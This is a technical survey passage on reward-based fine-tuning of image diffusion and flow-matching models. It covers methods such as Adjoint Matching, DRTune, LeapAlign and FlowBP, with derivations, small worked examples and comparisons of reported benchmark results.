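In a one-pixel example with $b = 1$, the base model's images are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a generator that is starting to collapse draws 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5. The image at 1.0 is on average 0.3 from the generator's other two and 0.5 from the base model's three, so its extra reward is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. The same calculation gives the image at 0.5 an extra reward of $0.45 - 0.33 = +0.12$, so the correction favours the image that differs most from the generator's other images.

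Passaro and colleagues tested DFR with RAM on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At a GenEval score of 0.95, the latent version had a diversity of 0.200 and a version based on DreamSim had 0.218, compared with 0.184 for the best ordinary RAM run. The largest gain came at a score of 0.96, where DreamSim rewards raised diversity by 29 percent, from 0.174 to 0.225, which is still a quarter below the base model's diversity. The extra reward made each training step take 3 to 9 percent longer.

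RAM uses the extra reward as a plain number for each image, so these results don't show what would happen with backpropagation. But the latent version is differentiable and needs no extra network, so a direct-gradient method could use it. Passaro and colleagues note that Flow Density Control, a 2025 method, follows the gradient of this general kind of reward.

**TMPO.** Li and colleagues keep the GRPO machinery but replace the goal of a high average reward. For each prompt the program generates 27 images and gives each one a target share of the probability, proportional to $e^{r_i/\gamma}$. It then compares this target $q_i$ with the share $p_i$ that the generator currently gives to the sampling run that made the image:

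$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

If two images have the same reward but the generator makes one nine times as probable as the other, Flow-GRPO gives both an advantage of 0, so the imbalance stays. This method gives the common image $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ and the rare one $\log(0.5/0.1) = +1.61$, so training makes their probabilities more equal. It can't bring back a kind of picture that the generator no longer draws, because no such picture will appear among the 27.

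Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with several methods. TMPO raised the score from 22.60 to 24.28, and Flow-GRPO raised it to 24.21. Converting their logarithmic measure back to distances shows that TMPO's images were about 30 percent farther apart than the base model's, Flow-GRPO's were about 5 percent closer together, and TreeGRPO's were 20 percent closer together.

Reward training rarely leaves a generator more varied, as it did here. The target shares may explain this, since they depend only on the reward. An image that the base model considers very unlikely gets as large a share as a typical one with the same score. ImageReward and HPSv2.1 scores rose about as much as with Flow-GRPO, so there is no sign that the added variety came from bad images. Li and colleagues, too, compared their method only with other methods that learn from reward values.

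### Weakening the training afterwards

LoRA scaling weakens reward training by changing the weights. DeRaDiff, from Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, leaves both generators as they are and mixes their predictions during sampling. At each step, the base model and the trained model each predict a mean for the next latent, and the sampler uses

$$\mu = (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\mu_{\text{trained}}$$

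before adding noise. (This is the case in which both models use the same noise level.) Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained one.

The formula comes from the tilted distribution. If training with penalty strength $\beta$ produced exactly $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, then

$$p_{\text{base}}^{1-\lambda}\left(p_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}\right)^{\lambda} = p_{\text{base}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta},$$

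which is what training with strength $\beta/\lambda$ would have given. A model trained at $\beta = 2{,}000$ and sampled with $\lambda = 0.4$ should thus behave like one trained at 5,000. The mixture at each step only approximates the mixture of the final distributions.

Manujith and colleagues tested this on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with alignment methods such as Diffusion-DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images. They trained models at six penalty strengths and, for each of the 15 pairs of models, used the more strongly trained one to imitate the other. The average error in PickScore was 0.00036, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. That standard deviation is under one percent of the average score, so the test covers mild differences in training, not a collapsed generator.

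They also tried values of $\lambda$ above 1, which extrapolate past the trained model. Moderate values still had an effect similar to a weaker penalty, but larger ones made the pictures worse and produced artefacts like those of reward hacking.

The formula has no exact meaning for a generator trained with DRaFT or AlignProp, because these methods have no KL penalty and aren't designed to produce a tilted distribution. Mixing in the base model's predictions would therefore weaken the effect of the training without matching any particular $\beta$. DeRaDiff also runs two networks at every sampling step, which doubles the computation for each image, while LoRA scaling adds none.

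## Adjoint Matching: training toward a defined distribution

LoRA scaling and early stopping limit how far training moves a generator, but neither determines the distribution of images it ends up producing. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues at Meta, 2024) first defines the distribution the generator should reach, then derives a training procedure that converges only to that distribution. The procedure still uses the reward gradient.

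### The target

The target is the tilted distribution from the first section,

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model draws a single number from a standard normal distribution, the reward is $r(x) = x$, and $\beta = 0.5$. Leaving out constants,

$$p^*(x) \propto e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{2x} \propto e^{-(x-2)^2/2}.$$

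This is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, so the tilt moves the distribution and leaves its spread alone.

Plain reward ascent has no such stopping point. If the generator is $x = \mu + \epsilon$, the average reward is $\mu$, which has slope 1 everywhere, so every update raises the mean, without limit. The KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the base is $\mu^2/2$, so the penalized objective is $\mu - 0.25\mu^2$, which peaks at $\mu = 2$.

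### Fine-tuning as a control problem

Like DDPO, Adjoint Matching works with the sampling process and not with the probability of the finished image. It charges for changes to that process. Suppose each sampling step adds some fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = x_t + h\,\big[\,b(x_t, t) + \kappa_t\,u(x_t, t)\,\big] + \kappa_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $h$ is the step length, $\kappa_t$ is the strength of the fresh noise, and the drift $b$ is the average movement under the base model. The control $u$ is the correction that training adds, and setting it to zero gives back the base model. Stochastic optimal control is the field of mathematics that looks for the $u$ with the lowest total cost:

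$$\min_u\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_t \frac{h}{2}\,\lVert u(x_t,t)\rVert^2 - \frac{r(x_0)}{\beta}\,\right].$$

At each step, the controlled and base processes draw from two Gaussians with standard deviation $\kappa_t\sqrt{h}$, whose means differ by $h\kappa_t u$. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is exactly $h\lVert u\rVert^2/2$. The sum over steps is therefore the KL divergence between the two sampling processes when both start from the same noise, which is why the squared size is the right penalty for a correction.

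### Why the starting noise spoils the target

Minimizing this cost does not generally produce the tilted distribution. The starting noise $x_T$ always comes from the same Gaussian, so training can change which images follow from a particular $x_T$, but it can't make a promising $x_T$ more common. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the optimum is

$$p^*(x_T, x_0) = p_{\text{base}}(x_T, x_0)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\beta} + V(x_T)\right), \qquad V(x_T) = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\middle|\,x_T\right].$$

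The extra term $V$ cancels the advantage of starting noises that tend to lead to high-scoring images.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose $x_T$ and $x_0$ have correlation $\rho$ under the base model. Given $x_T$, the image $x_0$ is then normal with mean $\rho x_T$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, and tilting this distribution adds $2(1-\rho^2)$ to its mean. The final mean should be 2, and it is when $\rho = 0$, but it is 1.5 at $\rho = 0.5$ and only 0.38 at $\rho = 0.9$. A deterministic sampler has $\rho = 1$, so the tilt has no effect, because each starting noise leads to a single image. Language models avoid this problem because they have no starting noise.

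### The memoryless noise schedule

An earlier remedy was to train a second model that draws better starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead make the sampler forget its starting noise, so that $x_T$ and $x_0$ are independent. The term $V$ is then the same for every start, and it disappears into the constant $Z$. They call such a sampler memoryless. For straight-line flow matching it needs noise of strength

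$$\kappa_t^2 = \frac{2\sigma_t}{1-\sigma_t}.$$

Putting this value into Flow-GRPO's noisy sampling step gives

$$x_{t-1} = x_t - 2h\,v_\theta(x_t, t) - \frac{h}{1-\sigma_t}\,x_t + \kappa_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon.$$

In a 40-step run, the noise added per step has a standard deviation of about 0.67 at $\sigma_t = 0.9$, 0.22 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.1. This noise overwrites most of the latent in the early steps and barely changes it in the late ones. For diffusion models, the memoryless sampler is DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and not DDIM.

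Some other schedules are memoryless too, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one lets users switch to another sampler after training, such as the ordinary deterministic one, and still draw from the tilted distribution. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains that a model fine-tuned with any other schedule must be sampled with that same schedule. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) shows that the sampler stays memoryless when the noise variance is multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. By Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' theorem, though, users can't freely change the sampler after training with such a schedule.

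In one test, training with constant noise of strength 1 gave an average ImageReward score of 0.01, compared with 0.88 for the memoryless schedule. Both scores come from sampling with the schedule used in training. The corresponding row for deterministic sampling has exactly the same scores as a run with a different $\beta$, so it is probably a copying error.

### One training iteration

1. Draw prompts and starting noise, run the current generator with the memoryless sampler without recording gradients, and keep the latents $x_T, \dots, x_0$.
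2. Score the final image and compute $g_0 = \nabla r(x_0)/\beta$.
3. Carry this vector back toward the noise through the frozen base model, using $$g_t = g_{t-1} + h\left(\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-1}, \qquad b(x_t,t) = -2\,v_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) - \frac{x_t}{1-\sigma_t}.$$
4. At selected steps, train $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ by squared error toward the fixed target $$v_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) - \frac{\sigma_t}{1-\sigma_t}\,g_t.$$
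5. Update the weights and start again with new samples.

The original loss also weights each squared error by $4/\kappa_t^2$.

In control theory, an adjoint is a vector that measures how the future cost changes with the current state. The exact adjoint carries the gradient back through the trained generator and includes the derivatives of the control costs at later steps. Regressing on it gives the same average gradient as differentiating the whole control objective. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues dropped terms that average to zero once the control is optimal. The resulting "lean" adjoint needs only the base model's Jacobians. Regressing on it does not give the true gradient of the objective before the optimum, but the optimal control is still the only point where training can settle.

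In the one-dimensional example, the backward recursion has a simple solution for small steps:

$$g_t = \frac{2(1-\sigma_t)}{(1-\sigma_t)^2+\sigma_t^2}.$$

The regression target therefore lowers the velocity by $2\sigma_t/((1-\sigma_t)^2+\sigma_t^2)$. This is exactly the difference between the velocities for data with mean 0 and data with mean 2, so a single perfect regression reaches the tilted distribution. One round is enough because the reward has the same slope everywhere. With a real reward model, the slope changes as the images change, so the cycle has to repeat.

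### What has to be stored

The program stores the latents and the vectors $g_t$, which take a few megabytes for an image model. It doesn't need to store the activations from sampling, because the backward recursion differentiates one network call at a time and the regression treats each step as a separate training example. The regression steps can therefore run in parallel. Training also needs the base model's predictions alongside the trained model's, and with LoRA, one set of frozen weights can serve both.

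Adjoint Matching saves memory more than time. With 40 images per update on two A100 GPUs, an iteration took 156 seconds, compared with about 99 for full-depth DRaFT and 35 for DRaFT-1.

Gradients can still grow over long chains in Adjoint Matching. The lean adjoint involves a product of Jacobians, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found that it grew roughly exponentially toward the noisy end of the chain. They therefore cap each term of the loss, and a capped term contributes no gradient. Only about a quarter of the terms from the first ten steps stayed under the cap. They also compute the loss at only 20 of the 40 steps. These always include the last ten, because training those ten well mattered most for the results.

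Two further changes depart slightly from the theory. Extra noise near the clean end of sampling lets the model move away from the base model faster. The method also computes the reward gradient on a version of the image whose last step adds no noise, because leftover noise distorted the gradient.

### The experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained their own flow-matching generator on licensed images at 512 by 512 pixels and then fine-tuned it with ImageReward. Each method had roughly the same computing time, and the results are averages over three runs. The scores below come from deterministic sampling without guidance. Diversity is measured with DreamSim, on a different scale from the one used earlier.

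| Method | ImageReward (trained on) | PickScore (held out) | HPSv2 (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.92 | 18.15 | 0.179 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 0.71 | 19.07 | 0.231 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 19.37 | 0.244 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 0.42 | 19.45 | 0.241 | 36.5 |
| Control cost, ordinary backpropagation | −0.55 | 18.82 | 0.197 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\beta = 0.001$ | 0.45 | 19.57 | 0.233 | 43.1 |
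| Adjoint Matching, $\beta = 0.0004$ | 0.67 | 19.71 | 0.241 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\beta = 0.00008$ | 0.78 | 19.76 | 0.245 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 scored by far the highest on ImageReward, the reward it trained on. Adjoint Matching with the smallest $\beta$ scored higher on PickScore and about the same on HPSv2, and kept about a third more diversity. Much of DRaFT-1's extra ImageReward score seems to have come from the scorer's quirks, since it brought no gain on these two held-out rewards.

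Stopping DRaFT-1 early does not close the gap. After 1,000 updates, a quarter of its full run, it still had a diversity of 38.5 but scored only 18.91 on PickScore and 0.219 on HPSv2. In about the same computing time, Adjoint Matching with $\beta = 0.00008$ had a diversity of 44.6 and scored 19.52 on PickScore and 0.229 on HPSv2. DRaFT-1's runs varied a lot at this stage, so the HPSv2 difference could be chance.

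In the row for ordinary backpropagation, training uses the same control cost and schedule but differentiates the sampling computation directly. It was unstable at the standard learning rate, and even at half that rate it learned much more slowly. The regression therefore helps substantially, beyond the choice of target distribution.

DPO, which learns from preference pairs, left the model about as good as it was before training. Here it trained on pairs the generator had made, with no curated pictures, so the result is weak evidence of how DPO performs in normal use.

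### Did training reach the target?

If a run had reached the tilted distribution, its scores would not change with further training or a different learning rate. Here they changed with both. With $\beta = 0.00008$, ImageReward was 0.22 after 250 updates and 0.78 after 1,000. In another run, a 50% higher learning rate and a small change to Adam's momentum cut diversity from 34.5 to 26.7 under the memoryless sampler. As with DRaFT, the result still depends on the length of training.

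The exact targets may also be much narrower than the trained generators. At $\beta = 0.001$, the largest value in the table, the target makes an image about 22,000 times as likely as another that scores 0.01 lower, if the base model gives both the same probability. The diversity in the table may therefore come partly from stopping training before the generators reached the target. In practice, $\beta$ is a strength setting that users have to choose by looking at results, although the scores changed smoothly across a 12-fold range of $\beta$.

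A tilted distribution also reflects the flaws of its reward. If the scorer overrates saturated colours, the target contains more saturated images, by the factor in the formula. Because $g_0$ is the reward gradient, Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable substitute for a reward such as JPEG file size.

The noisy, memoryless sampler needs many steps to match the deterministic one. At 40 steps, the base model scored −1.38 on ImageReward with the memoryless sampler and −0.92 with the deterministic one, and the scores became equal only at about 100 steps. Training at 40 steps therefore uses worse images than users would see. The fine-tuned model also did best with at least as many sampling steps as it had in training. At ten steps, it no longer beat DRaFT-1 on anything except diversity.

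### Removing the noisy sampler and the backward pass

Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, trace both main computing costs to the pretrained network inside the drift $b$. The backward recursion differentiates that network at every step. They replace the base process with one that generates plain Gaussian noise in place of images, and move the pretrained model into the reward. The target stays the same because

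$$\mathcal{N}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log \mathcal{N}(x) + \frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right) = p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density.

The drift of the new process is a number times $x_t$, so carrying the gradient backward means multiplying it by a known factor. If the Gaussian is a standard normal, the factor is $(1-\sigma_t)/((1-\sigma_t)^2+\sigma_t^2)$, the same one as in the one-dimensional example. The intermediate latents can also come from generating images in a few deterministic steps and then adding noise to them, as in pretraining.

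Both shortcuts need an approximation. The corrected reward includes the gradient of $\log p_{\text{base}}$, which Shin and colleagues estimate from one call of the pretrained network on the noised latent, and this estimate is biased at high noise levels. Adding noise to finished images gives the right intermediate latents only once the control is optimal, so the target is a fixed point of the training, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

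In their tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the new method trained up to four times faster than Adjoint Matching. With PickScore as the reward, it scored 23.16 on PickScore and 0.297 on HPSv2.1, against 23.00 and 0.292 for Adjoint Matching. Both methods lowered the images' CLIP similarity to their prompts, from 0.275 for the guided base model to between 0.25 and 0.26. The main comparison has no diversity score, which is a gap because the method's main attraction is its target distribution.

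### Giving up the exact tilt

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* drops the memoryless noise altogether. It samples deterministically, adds the correction directly to the velocity, and carries the gradient back through only the last few steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a model with 4 billion parameters, this cut the time per update from 345 seconds to 32. However, the result is no longer the tilted distribution. In the one-dimensional example, with the penalty set to $\lVert u\rVert^2/4$, the mean becomes $\pi$, about 3.14, while the tilted distribution has a mean of 2.

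Once the exact target distribution is no longer required, the penalty need not be quadratic either. With a fourth-power penalty, the size of the best correction grows as the cube root of the gradient's size, so a gradient eight times as large produces a correction only twice as large. This spreads training more evenly across steps, whereas a quadratic penalty concentrates it where the gradient is largest.

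The same work independently tests Adjoint Matching against the older methods by fine-tuning SiT-XL/2, which generates images of ImageNet classes, on HPSv2. DRaFT-1 raised the score from 0.183 to 0.296 and ReFL raised it to 0.297, while a stochastic version of Adjoint Matching that used only the last ten steps reached 0.319. On ImageReward, which was not used in training, DRaFT-1 scored 0.27, ReFL 0.28 and Adjoint Matching 0.49. Adjoint Matching also led on the training reward, unlike in the 2024 experiments.

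Adjoint Matching penalizes corrections equally at every sampling step, whether the step determines layout or detail, while *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) lets the penalty vary across steps. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) compares the control approach with methods from thermodynamics that can target the same tilted distribution. Those methods don't require a particular noise schedule, but they need a reward defined at every noise level, and ordinary scorers work only on finished images.

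## DRTune, LeapAlign and FlowBP: training early steps without a long gradient chain

Early sampling steps determine an image's layout. Plain backpropagation reaches them only through the long product of Jacobians that made DRaFT's gradient explode, and Adjoint Matching still carries a vector back through the whole chain. DRTune, SDO, LeapAlign and FlowBP, published between 2024 and 2026, keep only a few selected parts of the backward chain.

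### The fifteen terms of a four-step gradient

A chain of four flow-matching steps is enough to see what each method deletes. Let every step have length $h = 0.25$, so the noise level $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Write $G_i$ for the derivative of the velocity at step $i$ with respect to the weights, with the input held fixed, and $J_i$ for the Jacobian of that velocity with respect to its input. The full gradient of the finished image is

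$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} = -hG_1 - h(I-hJ_1)G_2 - h(I-hJ_1)(I-hJ_2)G_3 - h(I-hJ_1)(I-hJ_2)(I-hJ_3)G_4.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives 15 terms. Four of them, $-hG_1$ to $-hG_4$, contain no Jacobian and are the direct terms. The other 11 are nested. Six have one Jacobian, such as $h^2J_2G_4$, which accounts for how a change at step 4 alters the network's input at step 2. Four have two Jacobians and one has three. The number of terms roughly doubles with each extra step, so a 25-step chain has more than 33 million, of which 25 are direct and 300 have a single Jacobian.

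In the one-pixel model from the first section, $v_\theta(x) = \theta x$ with $\theta = 1$ and a starting value of 1, the latents are 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32. The direct terms sum to $-0.68$, the terms with one Jacobian to $+0.32$, those with two to $-0.06$, and the one with three is $+0.004$, for a total of $-0.42$. The nested terms shrink quickly here because the Jacobian is 1 and the steps are short. When the Jacobians are large, the terms with long products dominate and the gradient explodes.

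### Blocking the gradient at the network's input

DRTune (Deep Reward Tuning), from Wu and colleagues, deletes all the nested terms. It places the stop-gradient only on the network's input:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t), t) + c_t\,\epsilon.$$

The gradient then reaches an early step multiplied only by known constants, so the program can train step 40 without differentiating the network at the later steps, 39 to 1.

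The constants weight the steps differently. Dividing the DDIM update by $\alpha_{t-1}$ shows that each noise prediction contributes to the final image in proportion to the drop in $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ during its step. That ratio is about 10 at $\alpha_t = 0.1$ and 1.33 at $\alpha_t = 0.6$, so the steps between those two levels carry about 87 percent of the weight from $\alpha_t = 0.1$ onward. In flow matching, a step's weight is its length. DRTune therefore gives early steps a strong but bounded signal in a diffusion model, and weights all steps equally in a flow-matching model with equal step lengths.

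Each update trains $K$ equally spaced steps with a random starting offset. As in ReFL, sampling stops early, at a random step within the last $m$, and the reward is computed on a one-step estimate of the final image. For chains of 20 to 50 steps, the best $K$ was about 10% of the chain length and the best $m$ about 40%.

Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven rewards, one at a time, and gave every method the same budget of two hours on four A100 GPUs. The one new reward, for symmetry, measures the average pixel difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the image's standard deviation so that a blank image doesn't get the best score. A CLIP score kept the images consistent with their prompts. Each column below shows the reward that the generator trained on, and lower is better for symmetry.

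| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Symmetry error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, last 20 steps | 0.394 | 0.2491 | 9.91 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.390 | 0.2477 | 9.62 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT, $K=10$ | 0.376 | 0.2456 | 8.32 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | 0.340 | 0.2297 | 6.63 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | 0.406 | 0.2492 | 10.36 | 0.055 |

DRTune nearly solved the symmetry problem, while the other methods achieved almost nothing. Training on the last step also changes the early steps, because all steps share their weights, but this result shows that the effect is limited. A mirror-symmetric picture needs a different layout, which last-step training doesn't seem to produce.

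The gains are much smaller on the preference rewards. DRTune beat ReFL by 0.012 on HPSv2.1 and by 0.0001 on PickScore. AlignProp's low scores are weak evidence about random depth, because the shared settings suited it badly. Its learning rate was a fiftieth of what Prabhudesai and colleagues used, and the sampler added fresh noise at each step, which had lowered AlignProp's HPSv2 score in their ablation.

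The stop-gradient also helped when added to the older methods. DRaFT at full depth learned only with it, and AlignProp needed about half as many iterations to reach a similar reward. Without it, the gradient grew rapidly once backpropagation covered 15 steps or more.

An aesthetic score of 10.36 is a warning sign of over-training, since the predictor is supposed to rate images from 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues report that over-trained generators can score very high while their images get worse, and they relied on early stopping to avoid this. They published no measure of diversity and said they left out FID because their aim was to optimize a given reward.

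The DRTune paper does report a human study on a larger model, SDXL, trained on HPSv2.1 for 1,900 iterations with 25 sampling steps and $K=3$. The LoRA weights were scaled by 0.7 at generation time. The reward model takes much smaller pictures than SDXL's 1,024 by 1,024, so each image was shifted by a few random pixels before shrinking, which varies the pixels that receive a gradient. Three people judged each of 400 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model to SDXL in 69 percent of comparisons and to Midjourney v5.2, a commercial generator, in 37 percent. The gain over SDXL was smallest for photographs, which fits the fact that HPSv2 is known to score less photorealistic pictures higher.

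### One step at a time

*You Only Look One Step*, whose training runs an earlier section described, presents SDO (Shortcut Diffusion Optimization). When used to train weights, SDO amounts to DRTune with a single trained step, drawn uniformly from the whole chain, and no early stop. It adds a derivation of why the nested terms might be unnecessary.

The derivation starts from Picard iteration, a way to run all sampling steps in parallel. Each latent equals the starting noise minus all the velocity segments so far:

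$$x_n = x_N - h\sum_{i=n+1}^{N} v_\theta(x_i).$$

One can guess the whole sequence of latents, put the guesses into the right-hand side to get a better sequence, and repeat until nothing changes. The final sequence is exactly the one that ordinary step-by-step sampling produces. Differentiating it gives a gradient that contains the matrix $(I-A)^{-1}$, where $A$ holds the derivatives of the updated latents with respect to the old ones. This inverse expands into a series:

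$$(I-A)^{-1} = I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

In the four-step example, the series has four entries, which match the groups of terms above. $I$ gives the direct terms, $A$ the terms with one Jacobian, $A^2$ those with two, and $A^3$ the one with three. SDO keeps only $I$. An update on a single random step estimates the sum of direct terms up to a constant factor, so the program needs to store the activations of only one network call.

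*You Only Look One Step* also gives an upper bound on the error of the shortcut:

$$\frac{\lambda\,\rho\,L}{1-\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the reward gradient, $L$ limits the effect of the weights on one Picard update, and $\lambda$, which must be below 1, limits how much $A$ can stretch a vector. The argument is that $\lambda$ should be small because Picard iteration converges in a few rounds. But a small $\lambda$ would also keep the full gradient below $\rho L/(1-\lambda)$, and in the same work's experiments on Stable Diffusion, the measured size of the full gradient grew sharply with depth. The bound therefore probably doesn't explain why the shortcut works there. Even in the mild one-pixel example, the direct terms alone overshoot the true derivative by 62 percent.

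A better argument for the shortcut is that exact gradients did worse in practice. In one test, the program changed only an image's starting noise to make a classifier mislabel the picture. With 30 optimization steps each, the shortcut succeeded for 96 percent of 1,179 images, while two methods that compute the full gradient succeeded for about 52 percent. For reward training, the evidence consists of rising curves on the aesthetic score and HPSv2, which were also the training rewards, and nobody measured the loss of variety.

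### Two leaps pinned to the real trajectory

LeapAlign keeps one nested term and adds up far fewer steps. Liang and colleagues first sample an image normally, then choose two random steps $k$ and $j$, with $k$ the earlier in sampling. In the backward pass, two long jumps replace the chain. The first uses the velocity at step $k$ to predict the latent at step $j$, and the second uses the velocity at step $j$ to predict the finished image:

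$$\hat{x}_j = x_k - (\sigma_k - \sigma_j)\,v_\theta(x_k), \qquad \hat{x}_0 = x_j - \sigma_j\,v_\theta(x_j).$$

Long jumps miss their targets, so LeapAlign pins each prediction to the latent that the sampler really produced:

$$x_j = \hat{x}_j + \mathrm{sg}(x_j - \hat{x}_j).$$

The right-hand side equals the true latent because the two copies of $\hat{x}_j$ cancel, but the gradient flows only through the $\hat{x}_j$ outside the stop-gradient. This is called a straight-through connector. In the one-pixel example, a jump from step 4 to step 2 predicts 0.5, but the sampler reached 0.5625. The connector adds the missing 0.0625 as a constant, so step 2 receives its real input and the gradient still reaches step 4.

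LeapAlign pins the finished image in the same way, so the reward model scores the picture that users would see, not a blurry estimate. In the example the whole update is

$$-0.5\,G_4 - 0.5\,G_2 + 0.25\,\alpha\,J_2G_4.$$

Each trained step has twice its true weight because one velocity is used for two steps. LeapAlign shrinks the nested term with the factor $\alpha$ by feeding the network the input $\alpha x_j + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sg}(x_j)$, which has the same value as $x_j$ but passes back only a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient.

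Liang and colleagues also give more weight to jumps that land close to the real latents. If $d_j$ and $d_0$ are the average misses at the two landing points, the loss is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\max(d_j, 0.1) + \max(d_0, 0.1)}.$$

In the example, the jumps from step 4 to 2 and from 2 to 0 both miss by less than 0.1, and the weight is 5, its maximum. A jump from step 4 to 1 misses by 0.17, and the weight falls to 3.7.

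#### What the nested term adds

The main runs trained all the weights of FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 for 300 updates with 64 images each.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.308 | 22.79 | 1.05 |
| MixGRPO | 0.369 | 23.52 | 1.62 |
| ReFL | 0.385 | 23.63 | 1.35 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.386 | 23.64 | 1.34 |
| DRTune | 0.388 | 23.52 | 1.36 |
| LeapAlign | 0.409 | 23.71 | 1.51 |

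The last two columns are held-out scores for every method except MixGRPO, the policy-gradient method in the table, which trained on all three of these rewards. LeapAlign scores clearly higher than ReFL on HPSv2.1 and ImageReward but only 0.08 higher on PickScore, where every direct-gradient method gained between 0.7 and 0.9 over the base model.

The nested term explains little of that lead. With $\alpha = 0$, which removes the term, LeapAlign still scored 0.4064 on HPSv2.1, against 0.4092 at the best setting of 0.3. At $\alpha = 1$ the larger gradients made training worse. In a separate test that trained the earlier of the two steps *only* through the nested term, a moderate $\alpha$ beat $\alpha = 0$, so the term does contain a weak but useful signal. A version with one jump also beat DRTune and ReFL, which suggests that the lead comes from other parts of the method, such as scoring the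 finished image.

One ablation happens to show roughly how much results vary between runs. The loss is $\max(0, \lambda - r)$, where $\lambda$ is now a reward threshold, so an image below the threshold contributes the same gradient whatever $\lambda$ is. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 are both far above the average HPSv2.1 score of about 0.41 after training, so the two runs should have been nearly identical. They differed by 0.007 on HPSv2.1, 0.20 on PickScore and 0.10 on ImageReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.95 to over-aggressive optimization, but chance is a simpler explanation. If so, the gap between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.3$ is well within the noise, and so is LeapAlign's lead on PickScore. Few images are likely to reach the default threshold of 0.55 either, so it probably does little to restrain reward hacking.

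#### Layout

To test layout, the group trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with GenEval-type prompts. The GenEval score rose from 65.4 to 70.1 with ReFL, 71.0 with DRTune, 72.3 with MixGRPO and 74.2 with LeapAlign. LeapAlign did best on attribute binding (giving each object its own colour), which rose from 45 to 66 percent, and on spatial position, which rose from 19.5 to 30 percent. MixGRPO was better at counting objects, with 80 percent to LeapAlign's 72.5. Choosing $k$ and $j$ from the whole chain worked better than choosing them from its later half, which supports the claim that early steps matter for layout.

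These gains came from a general preference reward. Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium directly on the GenEval score and improved spatial position far more, so having the right reward seems to matter more than how the gradient is routed.

### Separating the backward path from sampling

FlowBP, from Wang and colleagues, turns the idea behind LeapAlign into a general recipe. The program samples an image without recording gradients and caches every latent and velocity. It then reruns the network, with gradients on, at a few of the cached latents, and assembles these reruns and the cached velocities into a new path that ends at the same image. This second path exists only for the backward pass, so one can design it freely. The design involves four choices:

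- **What the reward model sees.** It can score the finished image or a one-step estimate.
- **The active steps.** These are the steps at which the network runs again with gradients. They determine the memory use, whatever the length of the chain.
- **The weights.** Each active velocity can count for its own step length, or for a longer stretch of the chain.
- **The bridge.** The path can split at a step $j$, and a factor $\alpha$ sets how much gradient crosses from the part after the split to the part before it.

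The gradient of every such path has the form

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} = -\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}} w_i\,G_i \;+\; \alpha\,w_j\,J_j\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{pre}}} w_i\,G_i,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of active steps, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{pre}}$ contains those that come before the split in sampling, and $w_i$ are the weights. The first sum holds the direct terms. The second is the nested part, and it never contains more than one Jacobian, so no long product can build up.

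#### Older methods as settings

ReFL has a single active step, with weight $\sigma_i$, the whole remaining distance to the clean image. DRaFT-LV's active step is the last one. DRTune uses several active steps, each weighted by its own step length, and LeapAlign uses two with long weights and a bridge. Wang and colleagues group DRaFT-LV with ReFL and DRTune as methods that score a one-step estimate. But at the last step that estimate is the finished image, so in DRaFT-LV's case the description fits only the re-noised copies.

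#### Three new settings

**FlowBP-Sparse** has no bridge. It replays the full chain with the ordinary step lengths, using fresh velocities at the active steps and cached ones elsewhere:

$$x_0 = x_N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\,\tilde{v}_i.$$

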